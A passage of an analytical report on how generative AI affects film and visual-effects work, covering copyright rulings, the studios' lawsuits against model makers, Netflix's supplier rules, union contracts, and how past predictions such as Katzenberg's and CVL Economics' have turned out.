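An artist who supplies a drawing has a better claim to copyright. To make *Rose Enigma*, Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had a model turn it into a realistic image. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the result, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. It excluded the realistic depth, lighting and shadows, which the model added. The same reasoning should apply to the grey 3D mock-ups that newer video models accept as input.

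The courts have so far backed the Copyright Office. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his machine as its author. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026)). But Thaler said the machine had made the picture on its own, so his case doesn't settle how much human work is enough for copyright.

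Jason Allen's case may do more to settle how much human work an image needs to qualify for copyright. Allen won a Colorado art competition in 2022 with a picture made in Midjourney, and the US Copyright Office refused to register it after he declined to exclude the generated parts from his claim (The Fashion Law, *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*). In July 2026 he was still asking a federal court to overturn the decision (Romano Law, *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*, 2026). A win for Allen would hurt effects artists, because studios could then own generated images with less human work in them.

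Suppose a production films an actor running down a street and uses a model to add a collapsing tower behind him. The Office's approach would probably divide the shot like this:

| Part of the shot | Made by | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| The running actor | Film crew | Yes |
| The tower's layout, the camera path and the timing of the fall | Layout artist and animator | Yes, where still visible in the result |
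| Brick, dust and light | Model | No |
| Creative changes in compositing | Compositor | Yes, for the changes |
| The whole film | Everyone | Yes |

The Copyright Office has written that a film with AI-generated effects is copyrightable even if the effects on their own aren't (Troutman's *Who Owns Creativity?* (2025)). Copying the film is therefore still infringement. Reusing only an AI-generated dust cloud from it may not be, but the studio loses little from that.

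Ownership matters much more for a monster that the studio wants to sell as a toy. But an artist can draw the monster first, as Kashtanova drew the mask, and then use generative software for the modelling, texturing and lighting. A few days of design work may be enough to secure the most valuable rights. Copyright therefore gives studios a much stronger reason to keep concept artists and animators than to keep lighting artists.

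Copyright registration also creates paperwork, since anyone registering a film must disclose any more than trivial amounts of generated material and exclude them from the claim. *AI COPYRIGHT VIP* (2025) warns that this burden could be extreme for films that use AI at many points. Troutman, a law firm, advises producers to log every use and tag the files. Vendors already track thousands of files per film, so this requirement seems likely to add work without preventing adoption.

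### The studios' lawsuits against model makers

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. The studios say that Midjourney copied their characters to train its models and now supplies subscribers with copies of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Midjourney's defence is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

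The case against Midjourney is still far from a verdict. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved the procedure by which Midjourney must hand over all the pictures and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). The court had not yet ruled on Midjourney's request to reject the claim that it is liable for what its users generate. The timetables the two sides proposed in 2025 ran well into 2027, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025).

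Midjourney has tried to cite the studios' own use of AI against them. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported that in June 2026 the magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about that use, but only where it led to images or video for consumers. *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company also wants records of internal work such as storyboards. The company argues that these records could show that the studios also train AI on unlicensed material. If the records became public, they would also be some of the best evidence yet of how much work the studios have shifted to models.

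Other cases involve tools that film productions use or could use. Disney's suit against MiniMax, whose H3 model anyone can download, was still active in April 2026 (ChatGPTiseatingtheworld's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026)). Runway's models generated shots for *House of David*, and artists are suing the company along with Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt. The judge has moved the main hearing in that case to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026)). In October 2026, Midjourney and Runway asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI's fair-use defence against authors and news publishers, so they evidently think a ruling about text could affect them (PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026)).

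Productions that use generative models also risk infringing copyright. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out that the studios' suits concentrate on what the models produce. If a generated creature looks too much like another studio's, the film that shows it may infringe, however the developer trained the model. A collapsing apartment block or a stadium crowd carries much less of this risk, and productions have mostly generated shots like these so far.

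### Licences and models trained on licensed footage

A victory for the studios would probably change which models they use more than whether they use any. Their lead lawyer, David Singer, has said they don't want to stop AI technology or even shut down Midjourney, according to Сизов. Studios also own large film libraries that they can license or use for training. Lionsgate agreed in 2024 to let Runway train a model on its films.

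Disney licensed characters, costumes, vehicles and settings to OpenAI so that users could put them in Sora videos (Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*). The deal did little for effects vendors, since it covered videos made by the public, and OpenAI has since closed the Sora app.

Some developers avoid the dispute by training only on material they have the right to use. Moonvalley released a video model of this kind, Marey, in 2025, and Adobe says it trains its own Firefly models the same way. But the Firefly app also offers models from Runway and Luma, so using the app doesn't guarantee that a vendor is using a model trained this way. InterPositive trains on footage that its own team or the production shot.

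Models trained only on licensed material may cost more, or perform worse because they have less training data. The higher price alone is unlikely to save many jobs. Even if licence fees tripled the list price of Seedance 2.0, 64 attempts at a five-second shot would cost $146, far less than the $1,200 of labour saved on each shot in the earlier example.

### What Netflix requires from its suppliers

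Netflix published rules for its production partners in 2025, and they also cover vendors that build their own workflows from several models. Partners must disclose any planned use of generative AI and check it against five conditions, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes:

1. The result doesn't copy recognisable features of material that the production doesn't own.
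2. The tool doesn't keep the production's material or train on it.
3. The tool runs in a secure company environment where possible.
4. The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished work.
5. The tool doesn't replace performances or union work without consent.

If a use of generative AI meets all five of Netflix's conditions, telling a contact at the company may be enough. A generated shot for the final cut needs written approval in advance, because the fourth condition excludes material that will appear in the finished work (ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*). Changing an actor's performance also needs approval.

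Generative tools have already been used in roughly 300 titles this year, so Netflix evidently grants approval often enough that the rules do not act as a ban. The rules also depend on suppliers being honest about what they use, as the copyright lawyer Mark Lezama noted in an interview summarised by his firm (Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*).

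Contracts may have more effect on which vendors get the work. Troutman recommends that buyers make suppliers guarantee their rights to the material, and pay the costs if a generated work turns out to infringe or can't be registered. Eyeline can easily give Netflix that guarantee because Netflix owns Eyeline. A single claim might put a vendor with fifty employees out of business, but if the vendor avoids generated shots, it may lose the job to a larger rival that uses them.

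### What the unions have won, and for whom

Three American union contracts deal with AI in ways that could affect effects work, but they mostly protect other people.

| Contract | What it requires | What it leaves to the studio |
|---|---|---|
| IATSE's main Hollywood agreement (2024) | Members' work with AI remains union work, and nobody has to write prompts that displace a covered colleague | How many people to hire for the next film |
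| The Animation Guild (2024) | Notice when artists must use generative AI, and a chance to discuss alternatives | Whether to use it, and how many artists to keep |
| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union (2023) | An actor's consent and pay for a digital copy, and notice to the union before a studio uses a synthetic performer | Who makes the effects, and how |

The IATSE rule on prompts is weaker than it sounds for people on short contracts, because a studio that hires nine people for its next film instead of twelve hasn't made anyone displace a colleague. The 2023 writers' contract goes further by setting minimum staffing. Hannan, who writes about technology policy, recommends that IATSE demand minimums for film crews when it negotiates in 2027.

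SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative deal in early May 2026. Before the talks, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had pushed for financial penalties large enough to cancel the savings from synthetic actors. Such a penalty could keep human extras in crowd scenes, but it wouldn't stop studios from generating backgrounds, such as a stadium.

Few effects artists have a union contract. The *Avatar* unit and Apple's in-house team had about 107 workers between them when they organised, roughly 0.5% of the effects artists and animators employed in the United States. Marvel and Disney also have unionised groups, but most artists work for vendors that none of these contracts bind. *The Eternaut*, *Brasil 70* and *Glory* came from Argentina, Brazil and India, where Hollywood agreements generally don't apply to local crews.

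Stronger contract terms for studio employees could therefore shift job losses to outside vendors. If Apple had to keep a minimum number of effects workers, it could still order the same shots from a vendor in Vancouver or Mumbai that uses generative models and employs fewer artists.

### Viewers and awards

Audiences haven't yet given streaming companies much reason to stop using generative AI. Netflix volunteered the figure of 300 titles, and one of its executives repeated it in October 2026. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* treated this as a boast. May (2026) suggested a boycott of the service in *Hate generative AI?* after the July announcement. Viewers would find it hard to boycott only the titles they object to, because Netflix hasn't published a full list of those titles.

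In India, JioStar released a full season of *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, a series made entirely with AI, in 2025. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, the company's head of generative AI content, admitted that audiences didn't connect with it as the company had hoped. He told TheWrap that the use of AI wasn't the reason, because Indian viewers "kind of don't care" how a show is made. He has an obvious interest in that explanation. Viewers may dislike the results of AI, such as stiff faces, without objecting to AI on principle. Players' reviews of games show a similar pattern, in which games labelled as using AI get lower ratings but few complaints about AI.

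Pressure from other artists has had quicker results. It led Jorge R. Gutierrez to leave Amazon's AI programme, but he was responsible for only one of the three projects Amazon had just announced. Public anger can more easily make one director withdraw than change a company's plans.

The academy that awards the Oscars changed its rules in 2026 so that only acting demonstrably performed by humans is eligible, Hannan reports. The academy can also ask how a film used AI and how much of the work people did. Neither rule excludes a film with generated effects. Academy voters have already accepted AI in a performance. *The Brutalist* won best actor in 2025 after its editor revealed that software had adjusted the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. A producer who hopes for an effects Oscar still has some reason to keep artists visibly in charge, but most of the productions known to have used generated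 shots are television series, which aren't eligible for Oscars.

### Which of these limits could stop displacement

Of these measures, only minimum staffing would directly set the number of paid artists. To stop displacement, it would have to cover studios and vendors in India and Canada as well as California. Governments may have a better chance of partial success, because they already pay part of the cost of effects work and could make a tax credit conditional on the number of artists employed. Productions could still move to a country without that condition.

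The lawsuits are more likely to delay displacement than to stop it. A court could order a company to withdraw an unlicensed model, and productions that relied on it would need a replacement. But the artists' main hearing is nearly ten months away, appeals could take years, and licensed models are already on sale. Approval rules and copyright paperwork cause shorter delays, probably weeks on a single production, which should shrink as lawyers and producers get used to the requirements.

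If many viewers cancelled subscriptions over generated images, the cancellations could lead studios to cut back on such images much faster than a court ruling or union contract would. Netflix would see the loss in its figures within months.

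## How earlier predictions have turned out

Two well-known forecasts about AI and film work had 2026 deadlines. Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, predicted that an animated blockbuster would take less than a tenth of the usual work. CVL Economics, a Los Angeles consultancy, estimated how many American entertainment jobs AI would disrupt. Many bolder claims, including Nikola Todorovic's claim of a 95% cut in production costs, can't be checked because they have no deadline.

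### Katzenberg's tenth

Katzenberg made his forecast for November 2026 at a Bloomberg conference in Singapore on 9 November 2023. He recalled that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and said, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now" (Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*).

He didn't say whether he meant a tenth of the artists, the years or both. The fairest measure is probably total work, which would fall from 2,500 artist-years to 250. Fifty artists could do that in five years, or 125 in two.

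Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) soon changed Katzenberg's claim from less work to lower cost. A film's budget also covers voices, music, computers and management, so its cost would fall by less than its artists' hours. By this autumn the prediction had also become milder. According to Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026), Katzenberg had said that AI "could eventually" save as much as 90%.

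| Film | People | Time | Most work this could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzenberg's traditional film | 500 | 5 years | 2,500 person-years |
| His forecast for late 2026 | – | – | under 250 person-years |
| *Zootopia 2* (2025) | 697 | 5 years | 3,485 person-years |
| *Critterz* (unreleased), according to its producer | 15 | 9 months | 11 person-years |

The big studios' recent films have not come close to Katzenberg's forecast. Disney's *Fun Facts* gives the crew of *Zootopia 2* as 697, and Bleeding Cool's *Zootopia 2 Co-Director on the Film's Extensive Production Process* describes five years of work. Most of the crew will have worked on the film for only part of that time, but even if they averaged one year each, it took nearly three times as much work as Katzenberg's upper limit. *Toy Story 5*, released in June 2026, took almost four years (The Writing Studio's *Toy Story 5*). Pixar then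 reportedly cut 116 jobs, although the film had earned $957 million in a month (Creative Bloq's *Toy Story 5 made $1 billion*). Cuts of that size don't suggest that Pixar can do without 90% of its artists.

Both films were well under way before good video models existed, so they are a harsh test of Katzenberg's prediction. On a more generous reading, he was predicting what a film started in late 2026 would need, and such a film might not come out until 2028. Evidence could soon come from Katzenberg himself, who plans to launch a studio that makes films and television with AI (Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*). A small crew alone wouldn't prove him right about AI, because the Latvian film *Flow* won the 2025 Oscar for animated feature with a small team, a budget of about €3.5 million and ordinary 3D software.

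Katzenberg repeated the forecast in an essay published in September and predicted that lower costs would lead to more films, according to *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (Lang, 2026). He told Waxman that there would also be more jobs. If each film needs a tenth of the work, studios would have to make ten times as many to keep employment level, and Lang notes that Katzenberg gives little explanation of where the work would come from. Katzenberg's investment firm, WndrCo, has backed the AI animation company Cartwheel and the video company Reactor, so he has a financial stake in both predictions.

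### What CVL Economics counted

The figure of 118,500 jobs comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). It covers only film, television and animation, though people often apply it to the whole entertainment industry. CVL's total for entertainment was 203,800, including 52,400 jobs in games.

The Animation Guild and three other groups that speak for artists commissioned the study. They had an interest in a high number, since the Guild was about to negotiate over AI, but the estimates came from executives and managers. CVL asked 300 of them in November and December 2023 whether they expected generative AI to consolidate job titles in their division, replace them or do neither over the next three years. The respondents also estimated what percentage of jobs this would affect and named the most exposed roles.

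CVL turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry, then combined the scores with official job counts and data on each occupation's tasks. For film, television and animation, this produced a figure of 21.4% of 555,000 jobs. The method appendix gives no formula for the score and no threshold for how many of a job's tasks AI must affect before the job counts.

The film estimate rests on answers from 150 people, 30 of whom worked in radio and television broadcasting. The games estimate rests on answers from 60, including 15 from streaming services, social networks and similar companies. Some of the answers are also hard to believe. Only 25% of the businesses had a generative AI programme, yet 75% of respondents said the technology had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. Some may have been thinking of tools that staff used informally, but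 others probably answered imprecisely because the question was vague.

CVL wrote that the 204,000 jobs in its forecast would be disrupted, but not necessarily all lost. C21Media's *Generative AI revolution could impact 200,000-plus jobs in US, survey suggests* described them as "lost or severely affected". If "disrupted" means only that some tasks changed, the forecast may well be right, but it would be very hard to disprove, and nobody has counted such jobs.

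CVL's prediction can look accurate by coincidence if it is read as a forecast of lost jobs. Employment at US film and video production companies fell 20%, from 232,800 in February 2024 to 185,200 in February 2026. That is close to CVL's figure of 21.4%, which covers a much larger group of workers. But three-quarters of the drop came by November 2024, before OpenAI released its video model Sora to the public and while streaming companies were cutting their spending. In games, CVL expected AI to affect 13.4% of jobs, but only 6% of the people affected by layoffs in the 2026 developers' survey had heard AI or automation given as a reason.

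CVL also left out freelancers and any new jobs that AI might create. The first omission lowers its estimate and the second raises it. Both matter in visual effects, where many artists are self-employed.

The managers were more accurate about what the software would be able to do. Nearly half expected it to be effective at making 3D assets within three years, and it can now make simple props. But they may have misjudged which artists it would affect first. In film, 44% expected an effect on 3D modelling and only 26% on concept art, although concept artists were exposed first.

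### Sora from demonstration to closure

OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024. Within days the film-maker Tyler Perry said he had put an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio on hold because of what he had seen. He expected to be able to generate mainly sets and locations, and he feared for jobs across the industry, but he gave no date for these changes. OpenAI itself described models like Sora as a promising route to general simulators of the physical world.

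The second version of Sora launched alongside a social app in September 2025, and OpenAI suggested that it might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the language model behind the first ChatGPT. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45% (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue both the app and the service that let other companies' software use the model. The research team would continue to work on simulating the world, but for robots (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*).

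The largest studio deal ended with OpenAI's Sora app. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and invest $1 billion in the company. Disney+ would have shown a selection of videos by Sora users (Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*). The agreement lasted little more than three months, and a source told Axios that no money changed hands. Disney said it would continue to work with AI platforms, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

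OpenAI also backed *Critterz*, an animated feature meant to show that generative AI could produce a film for cinemas. It was due to premiere at Cannes and be released worldwide in 2026 (The Decoder's *OpenAI backs "Critterz" to show generative AI can deliver*). It missed the premiere after Sora closed, and its producers now hope to release it in early 2027 (Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026)).

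One of those producers, James Richardson, said that 15 people were making in nine months what would have taken 300 people three years, or 200 people four years (Futurism's *Sora, Not Sorry*). That would be 70 to 80 times less work, far beyond Katzenberg's tenfold saving. But the nine months can't include early development, since the first concept art dates from about 2022. The film also isn't finished, and until it comes out, nobody can judge whether a film of its kind would have needed 300 people.

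Rival models overtook Sora, and studios kept using those models, so Sora's closure counts against OpenAI's product and the films tied to it but not against generated video in general. The closure did show that a model can be shut down before a long production is finished. The public could use Sora for about 16 months, and Disney Animation says its animated films take three to five years to make.

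### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, perhaps because undated ones are harder to prove wrong. David Lebensfeld, who runs two effects vendors, predicted that final pixels would change little in 2025. That year *House of David* used more than 400 AI shots over two seasons, and Netflix released *The Eternaut*, which also included generated footage. Lebensfeld was right about the volume, since these were few shots compared with the 2,500 effects shots that a single Marvel film can contain. Anyone who expected generated footage to stay out of finished productions altogether was wrong within about a year of Sora's first demonstration.

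The reasons sceptics gave have also proved weak. Low resolution, for example, did not stop *House of David* from using generated shots. The sceptics had judged the tools by the standards of the most demanding films, but the first customers were series with smaller budgets and more tolerance for small faults.

Some sceptical statements described the tools available at the time rather than forecasting how they would develop. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* reports that several executives thought the output was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption, and says this may change.

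So far, sceptics have tended to underestimate how soon generated images would be usable, while enthusiasts have overestimated how soon large productions would need far fewer people. They could both be wrong because a model can produce a usable shot long before a studio has reorganised a four-year production around it.

### Stop-motion animators and *Jurassic Park*

Steven Spielberg originally planned to film many of the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* (1993) with go motion, a form of stop motion in which motors move a puppet while the camera shutter is open, so the puppet blurs as a real moving animal would. Then animators at Industrial Light & Magic showed him a computer-generated test. Phil Tippett, who ran the puppet work, said he was extinct, and Spielberg put a version of the line in the film.

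Tippett was right about the puppets, which effects films had largely stopped using for realistic creatures within about five years. But he was wrong about his own future, because the computer artists on Jurassic Park needed someone who understood how a heavy animal moves. His team helped build a metal dinosaur skeleton with sensors in its joints, so that stop-motion animators could pose it by hand and the digital dinosaur would follow. Tippett shared an Oscar for the film, and his studio switched to computer animation.

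The same technology took longer to change animated features, and fewer artists kept their jobs. *Toy Story* came out in 1995. DreamWorks released its last hand-drawn feature in 2003, and Disney closed its Florida animation studio in 2004, cutting about 250 jobs. Disney later made two more hand-drawn films before stopping again. The software didn't force Disney to abandon hand-drawn animation. An animation historian argued at the time, in Times Higher Education's *Pen succumbs to power of pixel*, that the decision showed management's lack of flexibility and vision.

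Computer animation nevertheless created far more work than it destroyed. It needed modellers, riggers, texture artists, lighters and programmers, and film credits for visual effects quadrupled between 2000 and 2018. Katzenberg, who ran DreamWorks when it abandoned hand-drawn animation, told a 2025 conference that AI resembles the arrival of computer animation in the 1990s (Kirsner (2025), in *Hollywood Veteran Katzenberg on AI*).

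### Digital actors after 2001

In 2001 the Japanese game company Square released *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a film with a realistic digital cast. Square hoped to use the film's heroine, Aki Ross, in other films as if she were an actress. Tom Hanks said that digital actors were coming and that the prospect troubled him.

*Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001) lost a lot of money, and Square closed the studio that made it. The following year Andy Serkis played Gollum in *The Two Towers*, which set the pattern for the next two decades. Cameras recorded an actor's movements, and animators applied them to a digital character. Motion capture gave actors roles they could not have played in their own bodies, rather than replacing them.

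Motion capture took over some routine animation, especially of walking and fighting in games, where animators had previously set each pose by hand. But companies hired people to run capture stages, correct errors in the recordings and adapt human movements to differently shaped characters, such as a creature with longer arms. Some of the new jobs were short-lived. Disney announced in 2010 that it would close ImageMovers Digital, a motion-capture studio with about 450 employees.

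Studios still cast human leads a quarter of a century after *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* starred the computer-generated Aki Ross. The fear that digital characters will replace actors has returned because a generative model can produce a face and a performance without recording anyone for that scene, while motion capture has always required a performer.

### LED walls after 2019

*The Mandalorian* made LED walls famous in November 2019. The actors stood in front of a huge curved screen showing a landscape. A game engine generated the landscape and adjusted its perspective as the camera moved. The camera recorded actor and landscape together, so a compositor no longer had to cut the actor out of a green background. Industrial Light & Magic said that more than half of the first season was filmed this way. Enthusiasts expected the walls to replace green screens and much location filming.

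Dozens of stages with walls of screens opened within three years, helped by pandemic travel restrictions, but seven years on the walls are one option among several. They suit car interiors, reflective costumes and places that a series returns to often. They save some green-screen compositing and travel, and the screens light the actors naturally. But artists have to finish the landscape before filming instead of afterwards, and the stage needs technicians to run the screens and the game engine.

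Directors also lose some freedom because the background is already part of the footage. If they decide a month later that they dislike the mountain behind the actor, someone has to trace the actor to replace it. A generated clip has the same problem, but generating another costs much less than reopening a stage.

### Why the pattern might not repeat

History only partly supports the argument, often made by people who are optimistic about AI, that each new tool frightened artists and ended with more of them at work. They overlook the workers whose jobs disappeared. Katzenberg concedes that the musicians who accompanied silent films were right to be afraid, since "those pit jobs did not come back" (Lang). Sound films created other jobs, but a cinema violinist in a small town couldn't easily become a Hollywood sound engineer. The optimists also tend to choose examples of technologies that ended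 well for employment in film.

Even where employment grew, digital tools may have helped only because the effects still took so much labor. A digital dinosaur didn't need a puppet, but it took a team of artists weeks to make, so directors who wanted more dinosaurs had to pay for more artists. That may no longer apply, because a tool that cuts the hours each shot takes makes it easier for studios to order more shots without hiring more artists.

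Some generative work still requires many people, as earlier digital effects did. Doug Liman's Bitcoin thriller planned for dozens of AI artists, and Eyeline still needs people to guide the models and repair the results. If directors respond to better tools by asking for harder shots, as they did after *Jurassic Park*, hours per shot may not fall as far as demonstrations suggest.

Unlike with earlier effects tools, developers can train generative models to do the new jobs too. People still had to decide how a computer-animated tyrannosaur should run, and motion-capture systems couldn't correct their own errors very well, so both technologies left lasting work for people. Developers have been closing the gaps in generated video much faster. For example, newer tools can edit one part of a clip.

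The speed at which generative models improve makes it harder for artists to retrain. Animators who learned to pose digital dinosaurs in 1992 could build a career on computer animation because the basic craft of setting poses and adjusting curves stayed much the same for thirty years. An artist who learns to repair drifting faces in generated clips may have less of that work once the next model produces fewer of these errors.
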